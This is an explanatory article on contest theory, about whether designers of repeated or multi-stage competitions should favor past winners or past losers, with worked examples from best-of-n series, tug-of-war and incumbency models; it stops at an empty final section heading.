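# Favoring past winners or past losers in repeated and multi-stage contests

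## What does it mean to favor a past winner or a past loser?

Contest theory is the part of economics that studies competitions in which rivals spend money, time or effort on winning and cannot get it back. Much of it deals with a single encounter, but many rivals meet more than once, and the result of one meeting often changes the terms of the next.

Suppose two sales agents at a firm compete for a bonus in each of two successive quarters. After the first quarter, the manager knows who sold more and can set the terms for the second. The manager could favor the winner by assigning them the better territory, or favor the loser by giving them extra help, such as more training or less paperwork. Firms often favor the winner. *Keep on Fighting* (Clark, Nilssen and Sand, 2014) cites research on sales forces in which the successful agents got the best territories, more training and less paperwork.

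The prospect of a better territory gives both agents more reason to work in the first quarter, but it may leave the loser with little reason to try in the second. Helping the loser keeps the second quarter close but makes winning the first less valuable. Ridlon and Shin (2013), in *Favoring the Winner or Loser in Repeated Contests*, study almost exactly this case. In their model, helping the first loser raises total effort over both quarters when the agents' abilities differ enough, and helping the first winner raises it when their abilities are similar.

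### Effort and bias in a single round

A contest is a competition in which rivals spend effort they cannot recover for a chance at a prize. Effort means whatever a contestant spends on winning, measured by its cost. The textbook chapter *An Introduction to Contests* lists lawyers' fees in litigation, campaign spending in elections and research budgets in patent races, which can all be modeled with the same mathematics.

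Models differ mostly in the rule that turns efforts into chances of winning. In a Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, a contestant's chance equals their share of total effort, as in a raffle where each unit of effort is a ticket. Someone who puts in 30 units against a rival's 10 wins three times in four. In an all-pay auction, the highest score wins for certain, and the losers don't get their effort back. *Heterogeneity, leveling the playing field, and affirmative action in contests* (Chowdhury, Esteve-González and Mukherjee, 2023) covers both with a general rule that puts an exponent on effort. An exponent of one gives the Tullock raffle, and an infinite exponent gives the all-pay auction.

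A bias is any rule or circumstance that changes a contestant's chance of winning at given efforts. In *Biased Contests for Symmetric Players*, Drugov and Ryvkin (2016) give a simple test: a contest between two players is unbiased if swapping their efforts also swaps their chances of winning. A bias can multiply a contestant's effort, and it is called a handicap if it scales the effort down. A bias can also add a fixed amount to a contestant's score, which is called a head start. Yu (2026), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, derives a formula that allows both. Each contestant's weight in the raffle is b + a·x^r, where b is the head start, a the multiplier, x the effort and r the exponent. Yu notes that head starts are usually a poor tool for a designer who wants as much effort as possible, because a head start partly replaces the effort its owner would otherwise have made.

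The multiplying kind is the easier one to work with. Suppose agent X spends x, agent Y spends y, and the rules weight X's effort by α. X then wins with probability

p = αx / (αx + y)

With α = 1, the contest is neutral. With α = 3, an hour of X's work counts as much as three hours of Y's.

Let winning be worth A to X and B to Y. Each agent adds effort until the last unit costs as much as the extra chance of winning is worth. One more unit from X raises p by p(1 − p)/x, so X stops where A·p(1 − p)/x = 1, which means x = A·p(1 − p). The same reasoning gives Y an effort of B·p(1 − p). Neither agent can do better by changing their own amount while the other's stays put, and that is what economists mean by an equilibrium. Adding the two gives

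total effort = (A + B)·p(1 − p)

*Biasing Dynamic Contests Between Ex-Ante Symmetric Players* (Barbieri and Serena, 2020) uses this equation throughout its analysis of a three-match series. If A and B are fixed, a bias can change total effort only by moving p. Since p(1 − p) is largest at one half, total effort is highest when the match is even. For a prize worth 1 to both agents, total effort is 2 × ½ × ½ = 1/2 at even odds and 2 × ¾ × ¼ = 3/8 at odds of 3 to 1, a quarter less. A small bias matters much less. Moving the odds from 50–50 to 55–45 reduces total effort by only 1 percent.

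Economists call this fall in both sides' effort the discouragement effect. The favored agent can win as often as before with less work, and the other agent gets less for each unit of work. In this model, both agents cut their effort by the same amount, from 1/4 of the prize to 3/16. *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests* also derives this symmetry. When the stakes differ, an even match requires biased rules. If winning is worth twice as much to X as to Y, the rules have to count X's effort at half weight.

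The all-pay auction gives a similar total in a different way. Both contestants choose their effort at random in equilibrium, since a rival could narrowly beat a predictable effort. With a prize of 1 and no bias, they exert 1/2 each on average, so their total effort equals the value of the prize. Clark and colleagues show that total effort falls to 1 − z when one contestant has a head start of z. For z = 0.25, the disadvantaged contestant works harder here, exerting about 0.47 on average compared with 0.28 for the favored one, who still wins slightly more than half the time.

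The rule "make it even" applies less widely beyond these two models than economists long assumed. In *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, Drugov and Ryvkin (2020) build a contest in which the higher output wins and output is effort plus random noise. A bias multiplies one contestant's effort by some number and divides the other's by the same number, and total effort rises as the match becomes less even. They find that only one of the common models fits the textbook account of discouragement in every detail.

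The evidence from real competitors is mixed too. Bommaraju, Arunachalam and Hohenberg (2025), in *Multi-Segment and Single-Segment Sales Contests*, ran a field experiment in which one contest for a whole sales force did no better on average than no contest. Contests within separate segments did raise performance, partly by making salespeople think they had a better chance of winning. This supports even matching, but Chowdhury and colleagues report a laboratory study by Fallucchi and others in which pairs of unequal ability produced more total effort than equal pairs. An even match is provably best for effort in a Tullock contest with fixed stakes and is a reasonable first guess in other contests.

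### Why a second round changes the answer

The equation for total effort takes A and B as given, but in the agents' first quarter they depend partly on the rule for the second quarter. If the winner gets the better territory, the agents are competing for both the bonus and the territory. If the loser gets help, winning the bonus means giving up that help.

To work out how much this matters, economists use backward induction. They start with the last round and find what each contestant would do, and what payoff each could expect, for every way the earlier rounds could have gone. Those payoffs become part of the stakes in the round before, and economists repeat the process back to the first round. The stake in each round is the value of winning it, which is the payoff a contestant expects after a win minus the payoff they expect after a loss. Barbieri and Serena call this the "effective prize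 spread."

Suppose the two agents are equally able, each quarter is a Tullock contest for a bonus of 1, and the manager announces at the outset that the first winner will have odds of 3 to 1 in the second quarter. An agent who wins with probability p and spends p(1 − p) has an expected payoff of p − p(1 − p) = p². In the second quarter, the favored agent wins with probability 3/4 and so expects 9/16, while the other expects 1/16. Winning the first quarter is therefore worth 1.5, which is the bonus of 1 plus the difference of 1/2 between these payoffs.

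If the rule instead gives the first loser the odds of 3 to 1, the second quarter looks the same when viewed alone, because one agent is still ahead by 3 to 1 and total effort is still 3/8. But the first winner now forfeits that 1/2, so winning the first quarter is worth only 0.5.

| Odds in the second quarter | Value of winning the first | Total effort, first quarter | Total effort, second quarter |
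|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 for the first winner | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Even | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 to 1 for the first loser | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |

In this example the manager should favor the past winner, as the economist Margaret Meyer argued in the early 1990s for a related two-period model. The result depends on the agents being equally able and on both quarters having a bonus.

It also depends on the agents believing the announcement. Once the first quarter is over, the manager can no longer change the effort that went into it, and would get the most effort in the second quarter by breaking the promise and making the contest even. Agents who foresee this will not work harder for a promised territory. Models of biased contests usually assume this problem away. In Barbieri and Serena's model, the designer commits to every bias before the first match, and both players know all the biases.

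A win advantage is a bias in later rounds that favors a contestant for winning an earlier one. A catch-up rule helps whoever lost earlier or is behind. The leader is the contestant ahead on past results, and the laggard is the one behind.

### How the rounds add up to a prize

What a win is worth depends on how rounds connect to prizes, and the research literature uses several structures that are easy to confuse.

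The sales agents compete for a prize in every round. Clark and colleagues study a longer version of this contest, a series of all-pay auctions with equal prizes, in which each past win adds a fixed amount to the winner's score. A contestant who falls behind always has a reason to keep competing, because the next prize is as large as the previous one. Being ahead also becomes less valuable as fewer prizes remain.

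A best-of-n contest awards a single prize to the first contestant to win a majority of the n matches. Winning a match matters only because it brings the contestant closer to that prize, so a lead creates unequal stakes even when the rules of each match are neutral. In a neutral best-of-three Tullock series, for example, the winner of the first match wins the second with probability 3/4. The length of the series also depends on the results. Helping the loser of the first match makes a third match, and so another round of effort, more likely, whereas the sales agents' contest always lasts two quarters.

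A tug-of-war also has a single prize, but the winner is the first to get a set number of wins ahead. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* that economists often use it to model long litigation and struggles for political control. With a required margin of two, a contestant who wins the first two battles takes the prize, but the contest can go on forever if the rivals keep trading wins, because each win by the laggard cancels one of the leader's.

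Deng and colleagues compare such contests by rent dissipation, which is total effort as a share of the prize's value. They measure effort by its cost, so total effort equals the prize's value minus the contestants' combined expected gain from taking part. A rule that raises the contestants' average expected gain must therefore reduce total effort.

Sometimes the early rounds carry no prize and only inform a final choice. A firm may watch two employees for a year and then promote one of them. The early results matter because the firm learns from them and may give the early winner an edge when it decides. Klein and Schmutzler (2021), in *Incentives and Motivation in Dynamic Contests*, compare spending a prize budget on repeated small prizes with spending it on one large prize that takes past performance into account. Their model predicts more effort with the large prize. In their experiment,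 the large prize also led to more effort, though the difference was smaller than they expected.

### What the designer is trying to achieve

Most of this research assumes a designer who sets the rules in advance and wants total effort to be as high as possible. That assumption fits a sales manager fairly well, but it fits other designers less well. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that a recruiter wants the best candidate to win, that the sponsor of a research race may care only about the winner's effort, and that in an election it may be better for the rivals to spend less.

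Sports leagues have reason to care about close competition for its own sake. O'Keeffe, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (1984), in *Economic Contests*, put the enjoyment of participants and spectators first among the functions of contests. Schmidt and Berri, in a study of baseball in the 1990s, found that attendance rose as competition became more balanced.

These aims can conflict, so whether a bias is optimal depends on which aim it is meant to serve. In a model by Runkel that Chowdhury and colleagues describe, raising the stronger player's cost of effort makes the match closer but lowers total performance. A catch-up rule that gives a weak agent an even chance in the second quarter may keep both agents working but make it harder for the firm to tell which one to promote.

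Some advantages arise without a designer, as in a war, where nobody sets the rules to get the most effort out of the armies. Clark and colleagues mention experiments in which winners felt more competent than losers and became more motivated, and they note that a winner may become an incumbent whom the loser then has to dislodge. Economists and psychologists speak of momentum when winning one round raises the chance of winning the next, whether through incentives or state of mind. The winning sales agent could gain such an advantage without any decision by the manager, if satisfied customers bring in new ones. The calculation for the second quarter would be the same as if the manager had assigned the winner the better territory, but nobody would have chosen the size of the advantage, and nobody might be able to remove it.

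## How does an early lead change effort when the rules are neutral?

In a series for a single prize, an early lead gives the two sides unequal stakes in the next match, even if its rules are neutral. A best-of-three contest is short enough to work out exactly how this changes their effort.

### A best-of-three contest, solved backwards

Klumpp and Polborn (2005), in *Primaries and the New Hampshire Effect*, introduce their model of American primary elections by solving the case of a best-of-three series between two equally able contestants. The prize is 1, and every match is an unbiased Tullock contest.

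When winning a match is worth A to one side and B to the other, total effort is (A + B)·p(1 − p), as in a single round, where p is the first side's probability of winning. Without a bias, p = A/(A + B), and the first side's expected payoff is A·p² plus what it would have after a loss.

The deciding match happens only if each side has won once. Both sides then compete for the whole prize at even odds. Each exerts effort of 1/4, so total effort is 1/2, and each side's expected payoff is 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4. Effort from earlier matches doesn't affect these choices because neither side can recover it.

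If the leader wins the second match, they get the prize. If they lose, they go on to the deciding match, which is worth 1/4, so winning is worth 3/4 more than losing. The laggard reaches the deciding match by winning and gets nothing by losing, so the difference is only 1/4. The leader spends 9/64 against the laggard's 3/64 and wins with probability 3/4. Before the second match, the leader's expected payoff is 1/4 + 3/4 × 9/16 = 43/64, and the laggard's is 1/4 × 1/16 = 1/64.

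In the first match, the two sides compete for the difference between those two payoffs, 42/64. Each side's effort equals a quarter of that amount, for a total of 21/64.

| Match | Value of winning | Total effort if it takes place | Chance that it takes place | Expected effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 42/64 for each side | 21/64 | 1 | 21/64 |
| Second | 48/64 for the leader, 16/64 for the laggard | 12/64 | 1 | 12/64 |
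| Third | 64/64 for each side | 32/64 | 1/4 | 8/64 |

Expected effort over the series is 41/64 of the prize, or about 0.64. The winner of the first match wins the series with probability 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 7/8, even though the two sides are equally able and each had an even chance of winning the first match.

### Why effort falls once someone leads

Total effort is 12/64 in the second match and 32/64 in a deciding match, for two reasons. First, less is at stake in the second match. The players' values of winning add up to 1, compared with 2 in the deciding match, because the laggard can only tie the contest and must then exert a lot of effort in the deciding match. With the same odds as in the deciding match, this would halve total effort to 16/64. Second, the leader has three times as much to gain as the laggard, and the resulting odds of 3 to 1 reduce total effort further, to 12/64.

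In a series, the discouragement effect covers all of this fall in effort. In his survey *Dynamic Contests*, Konrad (2010) points out that it also raises effort at the start. Contestants who expect an easy time once ahead have more reason to fight for the lead. This is why the first match accounts for just over half of all expected effort (21 of 41 parts), even though winning it counts no more than winning any other. A drop in effort after someone takes the lead is therefore weak evidence that the whole contest draws too little effort, since some of that effort may have moved to the start.

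In the Tullock case, total effort does fall when contestants see each result before the next match. Klumpp and Polborn compare the series with three matches held at the same time. When the matches are simultaneous, effort in one matters only if the contestants split the other two, which happens half the time. Each side spends 1/8 on every match, so total effort is 0.75, compared with 0.64 in the series.

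In Klumpp and Polborn's calculations, holding matches in sequence rather than simultaneously reduces total effort because contestants compete less after an early lead, not because a quick winner leaves some matches unplayed. If unplayed matches explained the reduction, a much longer series would draw much more effort, but a best-of-five contest draws effort worth about 0.64 of the prize and a best-of-99 draws 0.63. In the longer series, the first match alone accounts for about 56 percent of expected effort. A contestant who loses the first three matches puts about 1/5,000 as much effort into the fourth as the leader does. When matches are simultaneous, total effort equals the whole prize once there are seven or more of them.

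An early lead discourages later effort less when luck matters more in each match. Klumpp and Polborn repeat their calculations with an exponent of one half on effort, so that exerting more effort than a rival helps less. In a best-of-49 series, the first match then accounts for about 19 percent of expected effort, and its winner takes the series 75 percent of the time instead of 91 percent. Total effort is 0.55, more than twice the 0.25 expected in a single match with the same exponent.

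An early lead can also raise effort if the weaker side gets it. Klumpp and Polborn study a best-of-19 series in which one candidate's money is 20 percent more effective. The weaker candidate nearly gives up at the outset, and the two sides together spend only 0.058 on the first match. If the weaker candidate wins it anyway, spending on the second match rises to 0.318, because the early win has offset most of the difference in ability. A lopsided contest discourages both sides, and a lead makes the contest lopsided only if the rivals were close to begin with.

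A designer can remove the effect with biased rules, as Barbieri and Serena show for the best-of-three contest. Economists have tested the predictions using sports results and laboratory experiments.

### Patent races and primary elections

The theory began with research races between firms. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, Harris and Vickers (1985) studied two rivals racing to a finish line. They found that the eventual winner often behaves exactly as if there were no rival, and that competition affects the winner only in the first stage, if at all.

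Two years later, in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), the same two economists added chance to research progress. With chance included, the laggard keeps trying, but the leader tries harder, and efforts rise as the gap narrows. They proved this for a race along a single line, in which one side's progress cancels the other's, and, under further conditions, for a race in which each side has its own distance to cover. The best-of-three solution has the same pattern, with the leader making three times the laggard's effort and effort peaking when the score is level.

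Klumpp and Polborn applied the idea to politics. Candidates for an American party's presidential nomination compete in one state after another, starting with small states such as New Hampshire. In 1980, the Republicans George Bush and Ronald Reagan each put about three quarters of their campaign budgets into states that voted before March 31, although those states chose less than a fifth of the delegates. Klumpp and Polborn's model predicts this kind of front-loading. With 49 equal districts and Tullock contests, candidates spend more than three quarters of their expected total in the first two districts, or in the first seven if the exponent is one half.

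Klumpp and Polborn also looked at the ten nomination races between 1976 and 2004 without a sitting president. In most of them, the eventual nominee won a larger share of the primaries held from April on than of those held in February and March. If the nominee were a better candidate throughout, the shares should be about equal. The pattern fits the theory, but it could also have arisen because most of these races began with more than two serious candidates, some of whom dropped out, or because voters may like to back a winner.

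### When the higher effort always wins

Discouragement is most severe when luck plays no part in a match, as in the all-pay auctions that Konrad and Kovenock (2006) study in *Multi-battle contests*. Suppose again that two equal rivals play a best-of-three series for a prize of 1. In a deciding match, their efforts would add up to the full value of the prize on average, so each would expect a payoff of zero. A contestant who has lost the first match therefore gains nothing by winning the second, which would only lead to a deciding match with an expected payoff of zero. The laggard stops trying, and the leader wins the second match without effort.

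Being ahead after one match is thus worth the whole prize, so both sides compete for the lead as hard as they would for the prize itself. Their efforts in the first match add up to 1 on average. Although the laggard is then completely discouraged, total effort is as high as in a single-match contest, and all of it occurs in the first match.

This changes if the rivals differ even a little. Suppose the prize is worth 1 to one contestant and 0.8 to the other, which has the same effect as making each unit of effort 25 percent more burdensome for the second contestant. Konrad and Kovenock's formulas give total effort of 0.72 in a single match and about 0.54 in a best-of-three. If the winner needs five wins, total effort is zero, because the stronger contestant could make up for any early loss over such a long series and the weaker one therefore doesn't try.

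Konrad and Kovenock also ask what happens if every match carries a small prize of its own, as the individual races in a Formula 1 season do. A laggard then always has something to fight for. Take equal rivals, a final prize of 1 and a prize of 0.1 for each match:

| State of the series | Average total effort in the next match | Laggard's chance of winning it |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 1.1 | – |
| One side leads by one | about 0.055 | about 4.5 percent |
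| One side leads by two or more | 0.1 | 50 percent |

A contestant who is far behind is more likely to win the next match than one who is just behind. When the lead is two or more, the next match cannot level the score, so both sides compete on equal terms for the match prize alone. When the lead is one, the leader works hard to avoid a loss, because it would lead to a tie and a ruinous fight.

Konrad and Kovenock conclude that match prizes give the laggard a considerable chance of catching up, but this depends on how large the prizes are. With a match prize of 0.1, a laggard who is one match behind wins the next match to draw level less than one time in twenty. With a match prize as large as the final prize, this rises to one time in four. Small match prizes keep the laggard exerting effort, but the leader is still very likely to win the series.

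Equal rivals expect a payoff of zero at the start with or without match prizes, so their expected effort always equals the total prize money. Each dollar added in match prizes therefore raises expected effort by one dollar. Match prizes spread effort better over the series, but they don't increase the effort per dollar of prize money.

These are averages, and spending in a particular series can be far higher. Each time the series returns to a tie, the rivals again compete for nearly the whole prize, and what they have already spent gives neither a reason to stop. If they value the prize almost equally and need n wins, one contestant can spend close to n times the prize in the most extreme case, which is very unlikely. Konrad and Kovenock offer this as one reason wars can destroy more than the victory is worth.

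### The tug-of-war

Every match brings a best-of-n contest closer to its end. In a tug-of-war, the side that is behind can always cancel the lead, so we might expect both sides to keep trying.

Deng and colleagues describe the contest by a single equation. Let V(i) be the expected payoff of a contestant who is i wins ahead, with a negative i for one who is behind. Then

V(i) = V(i − 1) + π(i)·[V(i + 1) − V(i − 1)]

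The term in square brackets is the value of winning the next battle, and π(i) is the share of that value the contestant can expect to keep, net of effort. In a Tullock battle, that share is p², where p is the contestant's chance of winning.

Suppose a lead of two wins the prize of 1, so V(2) = 1 and V(−2) = 0. Write c for V(0), the payoff each side expects when the score is level. A contestant who is one ahead gets 1 by winning the next battle and c by losing it, so winning is worth 1 − c. For the laggard, winning is worth c. These two values add up to 1, and so the leader wins with probability 1 − c. The equation then gives

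V(1) = c + (1 − c)³ and V(−1) = c³

At a level score, the odds are even and π is 1/4, so c = V(−1) + ¼·[V(1) − V(−1)]. Putting in the two expressions gives

2c³ + 3c² − 6c + 1 = (c − 1)(2c² + 5c − 1) = 0

The solution c = 1 is impossible because it would give both sides the entire prize. The only other positive solution is c = (√33 − 5)/4, or about 0.186. Total effort is 1 − 2c, or about 0.63. A contestant who is one ahead wins the next battle with probability about 0.81, so the series returns to a level score less than one time in five.

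| Contest | Each side's starting payoff | Total effort | First winner's chance of winning the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single match | 0.250 | 0.500 | – |
| Best-of-three | 0.180 | 0.641 | 0.75 |
| Best-of-five | 0.181 | 0.638 | 0.81 |
| Best-of-99 | 0.184 | 0.632 | 0.81 |
| Tug-of-war, margin of two | 0.186 | 0.628 | 0.81 |

The last two contests have very different rules but nearly the same numbers. Klumpp and Polborn prove that as a best-of-n contest gets longer, contestants' behavior approaches how they would behave in a contest that ends as soon as one side has a large enough lead. Once a contestant is two or three wins ahead, the laggard has nearly given up, so how the rules treat a comeback hardly matters.

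Konrad and Kovenock (2005), in *Equilibrium and Efficiency in the Tug-of-War*, study an all-pay version of the tug-of-war in which contestants value a later prize less than an earlier one. They find that contestants make an effort in at most two neighboring positions, which they call "tipping states." Everywhere else, the side with the worse prospects lets the other win unopposed. If the rivals are equal and start in the middle, they fight one battle, and the winner faces no further resistance.

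If the rivals start in the middle but one of them values the prize somewhat more, there may be no fight. When a delay of one battle reduces the value of the prize by 5 percent, a difference of about 11 percent between their valuations is enough. The more patient the rivals are, the smaller the difference needed to prevent a fight. Konrad and Kovenock suggest this may help explain why animal groups and organizations settle many conflicts in stages, because a long contest can decide who gets the prize without much fighting.

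### Leads that last and leads that don't

Requiring a wider lead to win a tug-of-war makes it last for more battles, which could increase total effort. Deng and colleagues ask whether total effort can approach the value of the prize in a long enough contest, and under which rules.

The first result is an upper limit on total effort that holds under any rules. If the quickest possible victory takes L battles, total effort as a share of the prize stays below 1 − φ(1)^L, where φ(1) is the share of a battle's value that each side keeps when the two are evenly matched. That share is 1/4 in a Tullock battle, so the limit for a best-of-three contest is 15/16, far above the actual effort of 41/64. The limit approaches 1 as contests get longer. Total effort is therefore always less than the prize, but the limit doesn't establish whether it comes close in long contests.

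Deng and colleagues prove that in a tug-of-war, each win increases the leader's stake in the next battle relative to the laggard's. The leader is then more likely to win again, which widens the gap further. Beyond a certain lead, the leader is almost sure to take the prize, even if thousands of battles remain. Raising the margin required to win only adds battles in which neither side tries very hard, and total effort stays below a fixed share of the prize however large the margin is. Total effort is already close to its final level at a margin of three.

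Deng and colleagues trace this to a property they call exchangeability. Rules are exchangeable if only the number of wins on each side matters, not their order. A best-of-n contest and a tug-of-war both have this property. After two wins by X and one by Y, the position is the same whichever of the three battles Y won.

Under such rules, an early win counts as much as a later one, even in a long contest. Suppose ten battles are over and the eleventh is about to begin. Because order doesn't matter, winning the eleventh has the same effect on the final result as winning the first and then getting the other ten results. Deng and colleagues prove that total effort in such contests stays below the prize by at least a fixed amount, however long the contests become. Their proof covers contests that have the same rules for both sides and grow step by step, as a best-of-five grows out of a best-of-three,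 and in which payoffs approach fixed values as the length increases.

#### Winning several times in a row

If the prize goes to the first contestant to win K battles in a row, a single loss erases the leader's streak and gives the laggard a streak of one. The order of wins therefore matters, and earlier results soon stop mattering.

When K = 2, a contestant with one win toward the prize takes it by winning the next battle and becomes the laggard by losing. Solving the equations gives payoffs of 9/19 for the leader, 1/19 for the laggard and 3/19 for each side at the start. Total effort is 13/19, or about 0.68, compared with 0.63 when the winner needs a lead of two. The leader wins the next battle with probability 2/3 instead of 0.81, because the laggard now has more to gain from a win, which would make it the leader.

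Solving the equations for other values of K shows how far the two rules drift apart:

| K | Total effort when the winner must be K ahead | Total effort when the winner must win K in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Very large | 0.63 | Approaches 1 |

The last entry in the right-hand column is a theorem by Deng and colleagues. They also show that when K is very large, a contestant who has won five or ten times in a row still has only about an even chance of taking the prize, so the lead doesn't discourage anyone.

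#### Random resets and reopened positions

Random resets can have the same effect as a rule about streaks. Deng and colleagues model an otherwise ordinary tug-of-war in which, after each battle, the score returns to zero with a fixed probability unless someone has already won. If the lead required to win is large enough, total effort comes arbitrarily close to the value of the prize.

Resets raise total effort only when the winning margin is wide. With a margin of two, they don't change total effort, whatever their probability. A reset can then only undo a lead of one, and contestants, anticipating this, put proportionally less effort into each battle at a level score, which offsets the larger number of such battles. With a margin of three and a reset after half of all battles, total effort rises from 0.63 to about 0.69. Resets matter more when contestants would otherwise have time to build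 a lead that their opponent can't overturn.

In the third case, which Deng and colleagues call an iterated incumbency contest, a coin toss makes one side the incumbent. In each round, a shock such as a new technology may force the incumbent to defend its position against the challenger. Whoever is the incumbent after the last round gets the prize. The defense favors the incumbent. In one version, the challenger must win K battles before the incumbent wins any.

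When K = 2, the incumbent is in the same situation as a contestant who has won the first of three matches, so the best-of-three solution applies. If being the incumbent is worth 1 more than being the challenger, the incumbent can expect 43/64 and the challenger 1/64. The incumbent therefore loses 21/64 of the position's value to the threat of a challenge. The challenger gains only 1/64 of that, and effort uses up the remaining 20/64.

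As the number of rounds grows, starting as the incumbent becomes less valuable because the incumbent has to defend the position repeatedly, but very little of the lost value passes to the challenger. With a very large number of rounds, each side's starting payoff approaches 1/22, and total effort approaches 20/22, or 91 percent of the prize. If a challenge occurs in every round, total effort is 31 percent of the prize with one round, about 80 percent with five, and about 90 percent with ten. When shocks are rarer, total effort approaches the same limit more slowly. With enough rounds, a larger K brings total effort closer to the full prize.

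So a strong incumbent advantage in each round goes together with very high effort over the whole contest. In this example, the challenger unseats the incumbent in only one of eight challenges, but that is enough to sustain the effort as long as challenges continue and past defenses don't make the next one easier.

Deng and colleagues see the same pattern in markets and in nature. Nokia led in feature phones, Kodak in photographic film and Blockbuster in video rental, until new technology reopened each market. Parasites mutate and escape the defenses that a host's immune system has built up. Deng and colleagues offer these cases as illustrations and don't measure anyone's effort. Their model also leaves out the profits that a dominant firm makes every year and may use to strengthen its position, since the model's incumbent earns nothing until the last round is over.

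#### The general condition

All three cases meet a condition that Deng and colleagues call transient dominance. For a small number ε, such as 0.01, a contestant is in a weak position if the payoff they can still expect is no more than ε times the prize. The condition requires that, with a probability of at least 1 − ε, each side passes through a weak position before the contest ends. This means that even the eventual winner must almost certainly have been close to defeat at some point.

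If the condition holds, total effort exceeds 1 − 4ε of the prize, which is 96 percent for ε = 0.01. Before reaching a weak position, a contestant only spends and receives nothing. Their expected payoff at the start is therefore at most ε from the cases in which they reach a weak position, plus ε for the small chance that they never do. The two contestants expect at most 2ε each, or 4ε together, and the rest of the prize goes into effort.

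Conversely, if total effort exceeds 1 − ε of the prize, the condition must be met. This direction is less surprising, because two contestants who will together spend nearly the whole prize can expect almost no net gain, so both start in a weak position.

The condition is exact, but a designer can't tell from the rules alone whether a contest meets it. Whether a position is weak depends on how both sides will behave from then on, so the designer has to solve the contest first. In practice, the condition is a guide to what to look for: the lead must almost surely change hands before the end. A rule that lets the trailing side draw level now and then is not enough, since a tug-of-war does that too.

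#### What the results assume

Deng and colleagues assume two contestants who care only about average gains, value the prize equally and know all past results. They also assume that each battle involves luck and that effort has diminishing returns, which in a Tullock battle means an exponent of at most one. They conjecture that similar results hold for more than two contestants but do not prove this.

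The finding that lasting leads keep total effort below the value of the prize applies to contests in which the higher effort can lose. It does not hold in a best-of-three series of all-pay auctions, where the higher effort wins each match. This series is exchangeable and early wins in it have lasting weight, but equal rivals still spend the full value of the prize, all of it in the first match.

Deng and colleagues' result is also limited by the assumption that contestants value a prize in the distant future as much as one today, because total effort approaches the value of the prize only in very long contests. At even odds, it takes 1,023 battles on average before one side wins ten in a row. Leaders win more than half of their battles in equilibrium, which shortens the wait, but the prize would still be worth much less to rivals who discount the future.

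In some models, the laggard keeps trying for other reasons. Deng and colleagues cite one by Gelder in which a heavy penalty for losing can make a contestant who has fallen behind try much harder than the leader. *Fighting for Lemons* drops the assumption that everyone knows what the prize is worth. For example, two firms might compete in several stages for a patent that has the same unknown value to both, with each firm holding its own private estimate. A firm that loses the first stage learns that its rival probably has a high estimate, which suggests the patent is worth more than the firm had thought. This can offset the discouragement of being behind. In this model, total incentives are higher than they would be if all information were public, and they can exceed those in a single-round contest.

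## Why can favoring the past winner raise total effort?

Favoring the past winner can raise total effort because contestants work harder in the first contest to gain an advantage in the second. Meyer (1992), in *Biased Contests and Moral Hazard*, models two identical employees who dislike risk and compete twice, with an employer who can't observe how hard they work. The employer does best by favoring the first winner in the second contest. Early leads tend to discourage both sides, but the extra effort in the first contest outweighs the effort lost in the second.

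Since the employees are equally able, the first result reflects only luck. The employer favors the winner anyway, purely to make the first contest worth winning. A lucky quarter can therefore have a lasting effect on a career, which Meyer considers efficient.

### Why a small advantage costs so little

The sales agents' contest, with a bonus of 1 in each of two Tullock rounds, makes the argument exact. Let the first winner have any chance p of winning the second round, instead of fixed odds of 3 to 1. The expected payoffs from that round, p² and (1 − p)², differ by 2p − 1, so winning the first round is worth 2p. Each side spends a quarter of that, which makes total effort p in the first round. Over both rounds,

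total effort = p + 2p(1 − p) = 3p − 2p²

Without any advantage, p is 1/2 and total effort is 1. Raising p to 0.51 adds 0.01 to first-round effort and removes only 0.0002 from second-round effort. The loss is small because second-round effort peaks when the match is even, and the curve is almost flat near its peak. The gain is proportional to the size of the advantage (a first-order effect), while the loss is proportional to its square (a second-order effect).

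| First winner's chance in round two | Weight on the winner's effort | Effort, round one | Effort, round two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 1.08 |
| 67% | 2 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 1.11 |
| 75% | 3 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 1.125 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 1.08 |
| 100% | Unlimited | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

Each additional percentage point adds the same amount to first-round effort but reduces second-round effort by more than the previous point did. Total effort peaks at 9/8 when p = 3/4, where the rules count an hour of the past winner's work as three hours of the loser's. Any weight between 2 and 5 gives a total of at least 1.11, so a designer doesn't need to set it at exactly 3. An unlimited advantage produces no more total effort than no advantage, because the first round then decides both prizes and neither contestant exerts effort in the second.

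The 12.5 percent gain in effort comes with more unequal results. The same contestant wins both prizes half the time under neutral rules, but three quarters of the time under the advantage that raises effort the most, even though the contestants are equally able.

The argument also works without the Tullock formula. Klein and Schmutzler (2015), in *Optimal Effort Incentives in Dynamic Tournaments*, study a contest in which a manager observes each agent's effort plus random noise, and the second-round prize goes to the agent with the higher weighted sum of results from both rounds. Raising the first-round weight slightly above zero has a first-order positive effect on first-round effort but no first-order effect on second-round effort. They conclude that the best first-round weight is positive whenever there is a second-round prize.

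### One prize that the winner has to defend

Bang and Kim, in *Conflict in the Shadow of Conflict*, apply similar reasoning to a single prize that changes hands by force or litigation. The winner of the first fight holds the prize and then has to defend it once. Examples are a tribe that seizes a valuable resource and a firm whose rivals try to imitate its patented invention.

In the paper's simplest example, total effort peaks at the same odds of 3 to 1, where the attacker's effort counts one third as much as the defender's. Total effort is then 5/8 of the prize. It falls to 1/2 if the first winner's hold on the prize is perfectly secure, because there is nothing left to fight over after the first round, and also if the winner has no advantage, because nobody fights in the first round. A patent office that wants more research spending would therefore strengthen very weak patents and weaken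 nearly unbreakable ones.

Bang and Kim also show that the result can reverse. The result holds when effort rises in proportion to the stakes, as in a Tullock contest, or less steeply. If doubling the stakes quadrupled effort, concentrating the competition in one round would draw more effort than spreading it over two, and odds of 3 to 1 would yield about 19 percent less effort than either extreme.

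### When winning makes the winner more productive

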